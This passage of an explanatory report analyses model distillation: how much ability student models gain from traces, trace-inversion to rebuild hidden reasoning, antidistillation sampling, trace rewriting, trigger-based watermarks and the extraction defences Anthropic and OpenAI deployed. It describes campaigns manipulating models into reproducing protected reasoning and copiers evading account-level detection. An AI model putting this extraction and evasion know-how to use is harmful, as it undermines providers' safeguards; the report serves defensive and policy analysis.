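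Outside researchers have confirmed that the extraction OpenAI described was possible, though their work cannot establish who did it. The Hacker News reports that in August a group from MATS Research, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and a third organisation published a weakness in the way Claude, Gemini and GPT protect their hidden reasoning. It resembled the weakness OpenAI described in September.

ASIS International quotes an analyst, Qian, as saying that such beliefs are shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". An independent auditor could largely substantiate them by reading the logs in confidence and publishing only a verdict.

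Customers could check for relaying without access to anyone's logs. Moonshot and DeepSeek release the weights of many of their models, so a business that saved its answers from last summer could download the version it had paid for, run the same prompts many times and compare the results. A clear mismatch would show that the customer had probably not been using the model it chose, though it would not prove that Claude had written the answers.

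## How much ability passes through a model's answers

Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges in the campaigns it described in September, but that count does not measure how much the copiers' models improved. Developers have good reason to limit even honest customers if the improvement was large, but if it was small, the limits may harm those customers more than they protect developers. Results from published experiments seem to vary widely, partly because some compare the model trained on another model's answers with an untrained model, and others compare it with a badly trained one.

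### From copied style to copied reasoning

In 2023 the evidence suggested that copying achieved little. For *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with between 1.5 and 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Paid raters judged about 70 per cent of these models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of knowledge and programming, the models closed little or none of the gap between their starting point and ChatGPT. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but still got facts wrong. They did improve on tasks that the training answers covered heavily.

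The training method helps explain this. Most of the tokens in a chat answer are phrasing, so most of the corrections a student receives teach it style. In the railway example, the student soon learns to write "It arrives at" because every answer begins that way, but the time itself changes with each question.

A reasoning trace also includes the steps that lead to the answer. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so a student model that learns to write out its steps can do more calculation on each problem. Some of what looks like new ability therefore comes from extra computing when the model is used, and the copier has to pay for that computing on every question.

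A student model may need very few reasoning traces. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 difficult questions with reasoning traces from Google's Gemini. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 15 (26.7 to 50 per cent). The test is small, but the improvement is large for so little data. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, and the researchers suggested that the model had already acquired the ability in pre-training and that the traces activated it. If so, the model mainly learned a way of working through problems from Gemini's traces, rather than new knowledge.

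DeepSeek did something similar on a larger scale when it used its R1 model to train Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that this needed around 4 billion tokens of data. It compares the Qwen models' scores with R1's on MATH, a set of competition math problems, and GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
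|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How closely a student seems to match its teacher depends heavily on the test. The smallest student might pass for a successful copy on MATH, where it scores 13 points below R1, but it scores 51 points below on AIME, and on GPQA it does only a little better than the 25 per cent it could get by guessing. A copier also needs a fairly large model of its own to learn the harder abilities. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

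### Full traces and summaries

Anthropic trained student models on either the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 or summaries of them, to measure how much less a copier gains from summaries. It tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. Xu Chao reports that the student trained on full traces scored 80.4 per cent and the one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent.

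The first student solved 402 of the 500 problems and the second solved 359. The sampling error for a difference like this is about 2.7 percentage points, so the 8.6-point gap is unlikely to be due to which problems the test contained. It could still be partly due to luck in the training runs.

Xu Chao does not identify the student or give its score before training, and the meaning of the result depends on that score. If the student could already solve 70 per cent of the problems, full traces added 10.4 points and summaries only 1.8, so replacing traces with summaries removed more than four fifths of the benefit. If it started at 50 per cent, traces added 30.4 points and summaries 21.8, so the replacement removed less than a third. Summaries would nearly solve the provider's problem in the first case, but the student would still get most of the benefit in the second.

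OpenAI described a comparable test of its own in *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November 2026. According to O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, the company trained student models on coding and defensive security work, first by supervised fine-tuning and then with a small amount of reinforcement learning. Students given exact reasoning traces outperformed those given high-level summaries. O’Shei gives no scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

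OpenAI's result is more informative than a repeat of Anthropic's because it includes reinforcement learning. A student trained on summaries might catch up through reinforcement learning, in which case traces would hardly matter to a serious laboratory. A small amount did not close the gap, but leading developers use far more, and that might close it.

Both companies hide their models' reasoning traces and have a commercial reason to show that hiding them works. But Lambert, who is generally sceptical about how much distillation achieves, also thinks copied data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning.

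### Reconstructing a hidden trace

A copier may not need the teacher's real reasoning trace if it can produce a good substitute. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) describes a method called trace inversion, in which a separate model writes plausible reasoning from the parts of the answer that a customer can see.

The copier starts with an open-weight model that shows its reasoning. That model solves thousands of problems, and another model shortens each trace into a summary in the style of the provider's summaries. The copier then trains a reconstruction model to reverse the process. Given a problem $x$, an answer $y$ and a summary $b$, it learns to write the original trace $t$ by minimising

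$$L = -\log p(t \mid x, y, b)$$

In the railway case, the reconstruction model would be given the question, the answer "16:15" and a summary such as "convert the minutes, then add". It would learn to write out the conversion and both additions. The copier then sends new problems to the provider's model, passes the answers and summaries through the reconstruction model, and trains its student on the results. The reconstruction only has to be useful to the student, so it can differ from what the provider's model wrote.

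Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on DeepSeek-R1, whose real traces are public, so they could measure how much the reconstruction lost. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the reconstruction model had learned only from the 1.5-billion-weight R1 student in the table above. On JEEBench, a test of mathematics, physics and chemistry, the student scored 28.3 per cent before training and 43.7 per cent after training on R1's real traces. Training on traces reconstructed from answers and summaries raised its score to 36.3 per cent, about half the gain from real traces. With traces reconstructed from answers alone, it scored 29.7 per cent, less than a tenth of the gain. A provider that publishes summaries may therefore be helping copiers considerably.

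They then targeted GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model whose traces are hidden, and sent it 10,000 problems for $173.28. The table gives the same Qwen student's scores after different kinds of training. MATH500 is a 500-problem version of the MATH test, LiveCodeBench tests programming, and "R1-1.5B" is the small R1 student.

| What the student learned from | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
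| No further training | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |
| Traces reconstructed by a model that learned from R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% | 28.9% |
| R1-1.5B's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 22.9% |
| Traces reconstructed by a model that learned from R1-1.5B | 73.2% | 31.6% | 25.6% |

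The student scored 71.2 per cent before training, 19.8 per cent after training on summaries, and 76.0 per cent after training on reconstructed traces. Most of the gap between the last two scores therefore comes from the damage done by training on summaries. A programming score of zero suggests that the student had started to answer in a format the test could not use, since it seems unlikely to have forgotten how to program. Reconstructed traces improved on the untrained student by 4.8 points, a difference that chance could partly explain on a test of 500 problems.

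The student's improvement may also owe little to GPT-5.4 mini. With R1's own traces, which are free, the student scored the same on JEEBench and higher on LiveCodeBench. Another student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, did better with R1's traces on both mathematics and JEEBench. R1 and GPT-5.4 mini perform about equally well on these tests, so a copier that already has R1 would gain little by querying GPT-5.4 mini.

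Zhang and colleagues expect trace inversion to help most when the target is much stronger than any model whose traces the copier can get. The results for R1-1.5B support this. Training the student directly on R1-1.5B's traces made it worse, with a JEEBench score of 19.7 per cent. Using those traces only to train a reconstruction model, which was then applied to GPT-5.4 mini's answers, raised the score to 31.6 per cent, still only 3.3 points above the untrained student. A laboratory such as Moonshot would also start with a far better model than one with 1.5 billion weights.

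The student's mathematics score on MATH500 rose from 67.0 per cent after 5,000 queries, which was worse than with no training, to 77.6 per cent after 10,000 and 80.8 per cent after 15,000. (The 10,000-query figure differs slightly from the one in the main comparison.) The score was still rising at 15,000 queries, and real campaigns have collected far more data. The student's programming performance got slightly worse as the data grew, perhaps because the reconstructed traces resemble mathematics.

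Hiding traces therefore makes copying harder, but the remaining text is still useful. This is fairly good news for a health ministry that wants finished clinical notes. The notes would help somebody train a model to write clinical notes, because student models learn tasks that the training answers cover heavily. Without traces or summaries, the model would probably learn much less from them about reasoning in general.

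### Abilities the data barely mention

A finding from Anthropic weakens that reassurance. Anthropic says in its September report that, in its own research, a model distilled from a leading one could help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. Its explanation is that general reasoning ability helps with nearly every task, so a student model that learns to reason about code may also reason better about biological viruses.

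The claim is plausible, and fits what Muennighoff and colleagues found with their 1,000 examples. A student may have been pre-trained on a great deal of biology without being able to use it well. Better reasoning would then bring out knowledge the teacher never supplied. If so, a copier can get much of what it needs by asking the teacher ordinary questions.

But the same explanation weakens the case against any particular teacher model. If the danger comes from reasoning in general, traces from an open-weight model might bring out the same knowledge, and a copier would not need Claude. Researchers could test this by training one student on Claude's traces about ordinary subjects and an identical student on an open model's traces about the same subjects, then comparing the two on dangerous tasks. Anthropic gives no scores for its finding, so outsiders can't tell whether the added danger was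 large or whether Claude was especially good at producing it.

Anthropic also says that distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. This is plausible, because even the low end of Lambert's estimate for the February campaigns, 150 billion tokens, is more than seven times the amount used in Olmo 3's whole supervised fine-tuning stage. The large campaigns had plenty of text, so how well the laboratories could use it mattered more than the amount.

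### How much of a finished model comes from copying

Most of these experiments measure a student soon after it has learned from the teacher. A commercial model goes through much more training before release, and Lambert thinks distillation contributes less and less to the final result. When reinforcement learning was a small part of training, most of the improvement over the pre-trained model came from fine-tuning on good examples, which a copier could get from a rival. More of the improvement now comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts.

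Lambert expects copying to help most when a laboratory enters a field that is new to it. His example is CritPt, a set of physics problems on which American developers were far ahead. A laboratory could collect physics problems, get a leading model to solve them and use the solutions for a first round of fine-tuning. It would then have to generate and filter more data, and train the model further with extensive reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning sets have contained around a million prompts, and he says finding good prompts is often the hardest part. That difficulty may help explain why Moonshot and Xiaomi wanted their customers' real questions as well as Claude's answers.

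The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert says researchers who build fully open reasoning models have struggled to switch to the strongest teachers and often found that a smaller model works better. He has also seen many cases where a teacher's data unexpectedly made a student worse. Zhang and colleagues found a possible example of the first problem. A student trained on their tidy reconstructions of R1's reasoning scored 74.4 per cent in mathematics, against 72.2 per cent with the originals. They attribute the gap to the false starts and dead ends in real traces. The difference is too small to settle the matter, but it suggests why collecting a leading model's reasoning does not guarantee a good student.

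Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which people often cite as proof of copying. Lambert explains that a model trained to predict text picks up groups of words that recur in that text, including the teacher model's name. These slips are evidence that a model was trained on Claude's text, but they don't show that it learned anything useful from it. Contrary to the American agencies' advisory, he also thinks Claude Fable 5 probably came too late to have affected Kimi K3.

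Epoch AI thinks distillation helps more than Lambert does. It estimated that to match the students in the R1 table, an ordinary model would need several times as much pre-training on GPQA, but hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. A gap this large probably reflects training aimed at one of the tests, so Epoch AI looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests while using a sixth as many tokens. Its developers had also made other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit for what distillation contributed.

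People preferred answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 to those from the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although GPT-5-mini probably costs several times less to run. But GPT-5-mini does noticeably worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge, and the 2023 experiments showed that preference votes are a poor way to detect missing ability.

Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation can let a laboratory achieve what would otherwise take several times as much computing. It doubts that this is enough to make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so distillation could narrow their disadvantage considerably but still leave them behind.

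These estimates are closer to Lambert's view than they first appear. A laboratory can save a great deal of computing at one stage of training and still do most of the work itself. Beren Millidge lists parts of that work that a rival model's answers cannot replace: varied practice tasks that the model cannot cheat on, a reliable way to check the results, and methods for training on attempts by a slightly older version of the model. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies complaining of distillation, likewise says that the student model's ability depends partly on the copier's computing power.

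On this evidence, a student model trained on traces readily learns to work through problems in steps and to do tasks that resemble its training examples. Broad factual knowledge and performance on the hardest problems transfer less well, especially to a small student. The copier still needs a strong pre-trained model, enough computing power for reinforcement learning, and engineers who can tell when data from another model is making their own worse. Moonshot and Alibaba have all three. A small criminal group would probably find it easier to download a finished model than to distil one.

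### The missing comparison

None of this shows how much worse Kimi or Qwen would be without Claude. CNAS, which considers distillation a serious threat, acknowledges that measuring the difference directly would require training the same Chinese model twice under identical conditions, once with the copied data and once without it. An outside analyst would need the laboratory's untrained starting model, its private data, and the copied exchanges, which are scattered across several American companies. CNAS says none of these is available. Even with all of them, the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

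Comparing finished models cannot establish how much ability one gained from another's answers. CNAS notes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. That could be because programming is easier to copy than abstract reasoning, but it could equally be because Chinese laboratories put their limited resources into programming, which customers pay for.

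CNAS also argues that campaigns on this scale would be a "remarkable strategic error" if they brought the laboratories no benefit. Running the campaigns shows that the laboratories expected some benefit, but not necessarily a large one. Queries cost little compared with training, so a company might reasonably spend a few million dollars for a small improvement, or just to avoid falling behind a rival that was doing the same.

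A smaller experiment could answer much of the question without any Chinese laboratory's help. CNAS recommends controlled tests on models of different sizes, and OpenAI and Anthropic could run them because they have the traces and the computing power. They would train four copies of one open-weight model: one on its own correct solutions, one on an open model's traces, one on the proprietary model's answers and summaries, and one on the proprietary model's full traces. They would then give every copy the same reinforcement learning and test it at intervals, including on tasks that the training data did not cover.

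The useful measure would be how much computing each copy needs to reach a given score $s$. If $C_0(s)$ is the amount without the proprietary model's text and $C_1(s)$ the amount with it, the saving is

$$G(s) = \frac{C_0(s)}{C_1(s)}$$

Suppose the copy that learned from its own solutions needs 60,000 hours of chip time to reach 75 per cent, while the copy trained on the proprietary model's full traces needs 20,000. The full traces have cut the chip time to a third. But if the copy trained on an open model's traces needs 24,000 hours, most of that reduction was available without using the proprietary model, whose traces cut the time by a further factor of only 1.2. Developers who object to losing their investment should care most about this last figure.

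The control would not be perfectly clean, because any recent open-weight model has probably been trained on some reasoning traces. Millidge doubts that Microsoft removed all such traces from the training data of a recent model that it said had learned to reason from scratch, because the internet is now full of them. The experiment would therefore measure the value of additional copying, which is what a provider needs to know when deciding how much to show its next customer.

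It might also not predict what happens in much larger models, or on tasks that take millions of tokens instead of thousands. But it would show whether the copies without proprietary text eventually catch up. If they do, copying saves a laboratory time and money. If they level off at a lower score however long they practise, the traces supplied an ability that the laboratory could not have reached through that practice without them.

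## Whether a provider can serve users and still prevent copying

A provider can see a customer's prompts but not how the customer uses the answers. In February, Anthropic published a prompt resembling those it had received in copying campaigns. The prompt instructed Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Many honest analysts would write something similar. Anthropic recognised the copying only because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

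The provider therefore has to change the text it sends back, limit what each account can collect, or look for patterns across accounts. Limits on volume are an obvious start because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, a student model's ability depends partly on how many outputs the copier can get. But a copier who wants 10 million answers and controls 20,000 accounts, about the size of one network Anthropic found, needs only 500 answers from each account. Over fifty days that is ten a day, fewer than many office workers ask for, so a limit low enough to stop the copier would also stop those workers.

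A provider can learn more by comparing accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical kinds of requests at coordinated times. Moonshot was harder to spot because it used several types of account and reached Claude by several routes. Copiers can avoid such patterns by spending some time and money, so this detection works best against large, rushed campaigns. It would probably miss a start-up that slowly saved answers from one account in its own name.

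OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters in July that technology could help solve the problem of distillation, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). At the time, OpenAI was also pressing the US government to act. Some researchers have looked for a solution in the text that models produce.

### Text that teaches a student less

A model can usually continue a sentence in several good ways, some of which make worse training material than others. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a provider more often choose the ones that are worse for training. The method is meant for models whose reasoning traces customers can read, and it aims to make those traces less useful for training another model while keeping the provider's own model accurate.

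The provider doesn't know which model the copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. For each candidate next token $y$, it estimates how much worse the proxy would get at a chosen task if it trained on $y$. It then adds that estimate to the token's usual score:

$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\frac{\log p(y)}{T} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(y)\right)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability the teacher normally gives the token, and $T$ is the temperature, which spreads probability more evenly as it rises. $\hat\Delta(y)$ is the estimated harm to the student, and the provider sets $\lambda$ to decide how much that harm counts. At $\lambda = 0$ the model behaves normally. $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to one.

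Measuring the harm directly would mean training the proxy on every token in the vocabulary and testing it each time, for every word of every answer. Savani and colleagues avoid this with some calculus. Let $\theta$ be the proxy's weights, $\ell(\theta)$ its error on a set of problems, and $g = \nabla\ell(\theta)$ the direction of change in the weights that raises the error fastest. Training on $y$ moves the weights in the direction that makes $y$ more likely. For a small step, the rise in error is proportional to the overlap (the inner product) between those two directions. The overlap is the same from either side, so the provider can instead move the weights along $g$ and see how much more likely $y$ becomes:

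$$\hat\Delta(y) = \frac{\log r(y;\theta+\epsilon g) - \log r(y;\theta-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}$$

In this formula, $r$ is the proxy's probability for the token and $\epsilon$ is a small number that sets the size of the move. The provider computes $g$ once and stores two altered copies of the proxy, one slightly worse at the task and one slightly better. It then only has to run both copies while the teacher generates text. A token scores high if the worse copy gives it a higher probability than the better copy.

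Suppose the teacher is working out when the 14:40 train arrives after a journey of 95 minutes. It can add the hour first (60 per cent), add the 35 minutes first (35 per cent) or make a mistake (5 per cent). If each choice is one token, with invented harm values of −1, 1 and 1.8, a temperature of 1 and a $\lambda$ of 0.5, the probabilities become 34, 54 and 12 per cent. The teacher now usually adds the minutes first, which is equally correct but worse for training the student. It also makes more than twice as many mistakes, because mistakes are bad training material too.

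Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-weight teacher that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The proxy was a small Qwen model and the student a small Llama model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the teacher normally scored 72 per cent and a student trained on its traces scored 52. Antidistillation sampling lowered the teacher's score by 4 points and the student's to as low as 40. When they instead raised the temperature until the teacher lost the same 4 points, the student stayed at about 52. The proxy and the student came from different model families, so the provider may not need to guess the copier's model correctly.

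The loss of accuracy is more serious than 4 points suggests. The teacher's wrong answers rose by a seventh, from 28 to 32 in every hundred, and in a real service every customer would get those extra errors. The two proxies also need computing power. Together they had almost as many weights as the teacher in this experiment, though they would add little to the computing needed for a leading commercial model. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) adds that the method often produces unnatural or incoherent text at settings strong enough to hinder copying.

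The method also works only on text that can be worded in different ways, such as a long reasoning trace, and not on an answer like "16:15". Leading providers already hide their traces, so they would have to apply the method to summaries and finished answers, where customers would notice the changes.

Ma and colleagues propose a rival method that does not change the teacher. A second language model rewrites the teacher's trace before the customer sees it. The rewritten trace must still make sense and reach the same answer. They found that simply instructing the second model to make the trace less useful for training worked remarkably well. To improve the instruction, they had a language model propose new versions, trained proxy students on the traces rewritten under each, and scored each version by how much accuracy those students lost.

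The best version cut student accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent, while the teacher's accuracy held steady or improved. Stronger students lost more than weaker ones, perhaps because they learned the spoiled reasoning more thoroughly. If this held for models as large as Moonshot's or Alibaba's, it would help a provider worried about copying by those companies. But the provider would have to pay for a second model to process every trace, and customers would wait longer.

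Lossless anti-distillation sampling limits what a copier gains by pooling accounts. To spare honest customers any change, it keeps the distribution of answers that each account receives the same. One simple way to do this would be to reuse random numbers across accounts. A model picks each token by a random draw, so 1,000 accounts that send the same question normally get 1,000 independent answers. The provider could instead use one set of random numbers the first time each account asks that question, another set the second time, and so on. A customer who asked ten times would still get ten ordinary answers, but 1,000 accounts that each asked once would all get the same answer.

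This would hinder a copier who wanted to estimate the model's probabilities. If an answer has probability $p$, the typical error of an estimate from $n$ independent draws is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A copier estimating a probability of 80 per cent from 1,000 independent draws would typically be off by 1.3 percentage points. If the provider returned the same draw every time the question was asked, the typical error would be 40 points. But this would not hinder a copier that sends each question only once, and a good training set consists mostly of different questions. A copier could also get fresh draws by slightly rewording a question, unless the provider treated similar questions as identical.

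### Watermarks that pass into a student

A provider that cannot prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. Ma and colleagues use their rewriting method to plant an association between a chosen trigger and a chosen target phrase in the traces. A student model that trains on enough of these traces learns the association, so the developer can send the trigger to a suspect model and check whether it responds with the target phrase.

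Earlier watermarks for this purpose mostly change how often certain tokens appear. Ma and colleagues object that these methods raise too many false alarms, which lets a copier plausibly deny copying. They report that their method needs few test questions and has essentially no false alarms. In principle, a few questions can be enough. If an unrelated model would produce the target by chance once in a hundred tries, it would match five separate triggers about once in ten billion.

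Even if the match were certain, it would show only that the suspect model had learned from marked text. Customers publish much of what Claude writes for them, so a developer could innocently pick up the association by training on text from the web. A provider could reduce this doubt by planting a different association in each suspicious account's answers, which would also identify the account that leaked them.

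Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermarking works* explains that the mark's purpose is to help estimate whether Claude was involved in writing a text, as the EU's AI Act requires. The mark carries no information that could identify the person, organisation or chat behind the text. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means Anthropic cannot use the mark to find a copier's account.

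### Copiers who adapt

The main results for antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting come from student models trained on the traces as given. A serious laboratory would first train a small model on a few thousand answers to see whether it improved. Model builders already have reason to run such checks, because Nathan Lambert has often seen a teacher's data make a student worse for no obvious reason.

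A copier that found the traces spoiled could discard them and keep the final answers, which trace rewriting leaves correct. It could use those answers to check its own model's attempts at the same problems. The answer "16:15", for example, is enough to check a thousand attempts at the railway problem. The copier could then train its model on the attempts that succeeded.

The copier could also discard the spoiled traces and reconstruct the reasoning from the answers alone, though Zhang and colleagues recovered little of the reasoning's benefit that way. Spoiling the traces would therefore still hurt such a copier, but hardly more than hiding them would, and the provider would also have to pay for the rewriting.

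A small test can make a defence look better than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment on GPT-5.4 mini, the student had not yet overtaken its untrained score in mathematics at 5,000 queries, so anyone who stopped there would have concluded that hiding the traces worked. A claim that a defence works therefore means little unless readers know how many queries the copier could make and what other data it had.

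Some defences are weak because they distort every answer in the same way. Savani and colleagues point out that a copier can learn to reverse a fixed distortion from saved pairs of questions and answers. Their method is harder to reverse because the distortion changes with every token and depends on a proxy the copier cannot see.

Watermarks also become less reliable when copiers adapt. Ma and colleagues assume that the copier is trying to reproduce a single teacher, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused Moonshot of copying their models, which suggests that laboratories draw on several teachers. If a copier used another model to paraphrase the traces before training, the planted association might not survive.

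A copier can work on text it already has for as long as it likes, and the provider never learns which attempts failed. When the copier has to get past a filter on the provider's own computers, each failed attempt uses up some of the copier's resources and gives the provider evidence about the account. Anthropic and OpenAI have built their main published defences around this advantage.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed

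Both companies concentrate on stopping reasoning traces from leaking. This is difficult because a model may need its earlier reasoning to continue a task, so the customer's software receives a protected record of it and sends that record back with the next request. According to OpenAI, the operators of the campaign it disclosed in September manipulated the models into reproducing the protected reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. They did this partly by moving records from one conversation to another.

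*Preserved thinking*, a developer guide in Anthropic's Claude Platform Docs, describes how Anthropic guards against this kind of abuse. When a request includes a record of earlier reasoning, the API checks whether the current model is allowed to read it. An older model cannot read a newer one's reasoning, so a copier can't use a less protected model to get at the reasoning of a better one. The API also checks whether anything before the record has changed, including the standing instructions, the list of tools and every earlier message. If anything has, the API rejects the request or drops the reasoning, whichever the developer has chosen.

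The check for changes applies by default only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, which spares established customers but makes older accounts somewhat useful to copiers. The check on which model may read a record applies to everyone. Xu Chao reports that for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic also limits the reasoning to the organisation that requested it, so a network of false accounts cannot share records unless the accounts belong to the same organisation.

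OpenAI made a similar change with GPT-6.2, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a report from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The company also trains its models to refuse requests for hidden reasoning, using past successful attacks as examples, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier, a model that sorts text into allowed and forbidden, screens each request. Another screens the answer and anything the model passes to outside tools, because reasoning could leak through those tools without appearing in the answer.

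Anthropic runs a two-stage classifier on its main commercial models to detect attempts to copy them. Xu Chao writes that its accuracy is close to that of the safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits, and Anthropic has closed some within two hours of their first attempt.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
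| What the company measured | Reasoning that copiers extracted on its own platform | Success of simulated attacks by six AI models |
| Reported change | Down by about 90 to 99% | Earlier reasoning: from 54.0% to 0.2%. Current reasoning: from 22.9% to 0.9% |
| Honest requests blocked by mistake | Under 0.1% | No figure |
| Accounts closed | Tens of thousands | Thousands to tens of thousands a week |

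Anthropic calls its figure "early evidence" and describes it as a fall in the data that distillers harvest. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim, that distillers extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". That could be true even if they still collect as many finished answers as before. The figure also covers only Anthropic's own platform, so it leaves out any extraction through cloud hosts.

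Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. If a copier found a method that the classifiers missed, the measured amount would fall while the real amount rose. Even a true reduction of this size might leave copiers with enough data to be useful. A campaign that had been collecting 100 billion tokens of reasoning would still get between 1 billion and 10 billion, and DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to train its Qwen student models.

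OpenAI's test used attacking models that saw only what an outside customer would see and changed tactics in response to the answers they got. This makes it a much better test than one that replays old attacks, and it does not depend on spotting real copiers. Extracting the reasoning behind an answer to a previous question ("earlier reasoning" in the table) became 270 times less likely to succeed. Extracting the reasoning behind the answer the model is giving now ("current reasoning") became about 25 times less likely to succeed.

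The comparison is between GPT-6 Astra with its original defences and GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones, so some of the improvement may come from the newer model itself. OpenAI chose the attackers, which were six AI models. People with a commercial motive and several months to work might do better.

A success rate of 0.2 per cent also leaves some extraction possible. Suppose each attempt costs two cents and succeeds independently at that rate. A successful extraction would take 500 attempts on average and cost $10, compared with about four cents at the old rate. A thousand traces would cost $10,000. Muennighoff and colleagues greatly improved a weak reasoner with a thousand traces, so a determined small team could still afford enough to be useful. But it would have to make half a million attempts without losing its accounts, and a laboratory that wanted millions of traces would need billions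 of attempts. Account bans therefore provide much of the protection that might seem, from the 0.2 per cent figure, to come from the model itself.

None of these measures stops a customer from saving final answers, which are enough to train a narrow model, such as one that writes clinical notes. A customer whose account looks honest will get these answers as long as the account stays within its limits.

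### What honest customers pay

Helen Toner told the Senate that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to access. She was speaking about misuse in general, but the new defences against copying are a good example of this trade-off.

The first drawback is for programmers, because many applications edit a conversation as it goes along. A clinical-notes assistant might put today's date in its standing instructions, correct the patient's record in the first message, or shorten old test results to save money. The Claude guide lists such changes among those that make earlier reasoning invalid. On a new account, the assistant could start returning errors after midnight because the date had changed. The developer can avoid this by only adding to the end of a conversation, as Anthropic's own applications already do.

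The developer may miss the problem if they test the assistant on an old account that is exempt from the check, then sell it to hospitals whose newer accounts are not. Anthropic offers a setting that reports the mismatches without enforcing the rule, so a careful developer can find them before selling the assistant.

OpenAI's customers have to do much the same work. 日本時事新聞 reports that if their software changes the conversation history, the model loses its reasoning and has to redo it, which costs more, takes longer and can make the answers worse. OpenAI provides a tool for shortening conversations without losing what follows.

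Mistaken blocks are rarer but harder to plan for. At a rate of exactly 0.1 per cent, a ministry that sent 200,000 notes a day would have 200 blocked. Software that makes 500 requests to complete one long task would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one block, if blocks fell at random:

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 0.39$$

A customer who asks a model to explain its steps presumably looks more like a copier than one who asks for a translation, so safety testers, teachers and auditors are likely to be mistaken for copiers more often than other customers. A single average error rate cannot show this difference, and Anthropic could help by publishing the rate for each kind of customer.

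Even a very accurate classifier may block more honest requests than copying attempts. Suppose a provider gets 100 million requests a day, and one in a thousand is an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. A classifier that caught 90 per cent of the attempts and wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of the other requests would stop 90,000 attempts and 99,900 honest requests. A single block is therefore weak evidence against a customer, and closing accounts after one block would punish many innocent people. Anthropic is right to reserve its tighter limits for accounts with repeated attempts.

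Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged for requests blocked by a safeguard whose error rate is below 0.1 per cent. At two cents a request, the ministry would lose $4 a day. That matters far less than the delay to 200 patients' notes, but charging a customer for the provider's mistake is still odd. Refunding customers who appeal successfully would cost Anthropic little, and copiers, who make far more attempts, would still pay.

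OpenAI's document gives no rate of mistaken blocks. The fall from 54.0 to 0.2 per cent is therefore incomplete evidence, since a company could reach zero by refusing every request that mentioned reasoning. OpenAI says it trained its models to keep answering ordinary requests for explanations, and publishing the rate of mistaken blocks would show how well that worked.

Hidden reasoning affects far more people than blocks do. O'Shei, a programmer, objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to read them when a model works alone for long periods. He accepts that a trace is not always a reliable account of what the model is doing, but says it is often the first sign of a problem. A user who sees a model planning to delete the wrong files can stop it, whereas one who sees only the finished action would need a backup to restore them.

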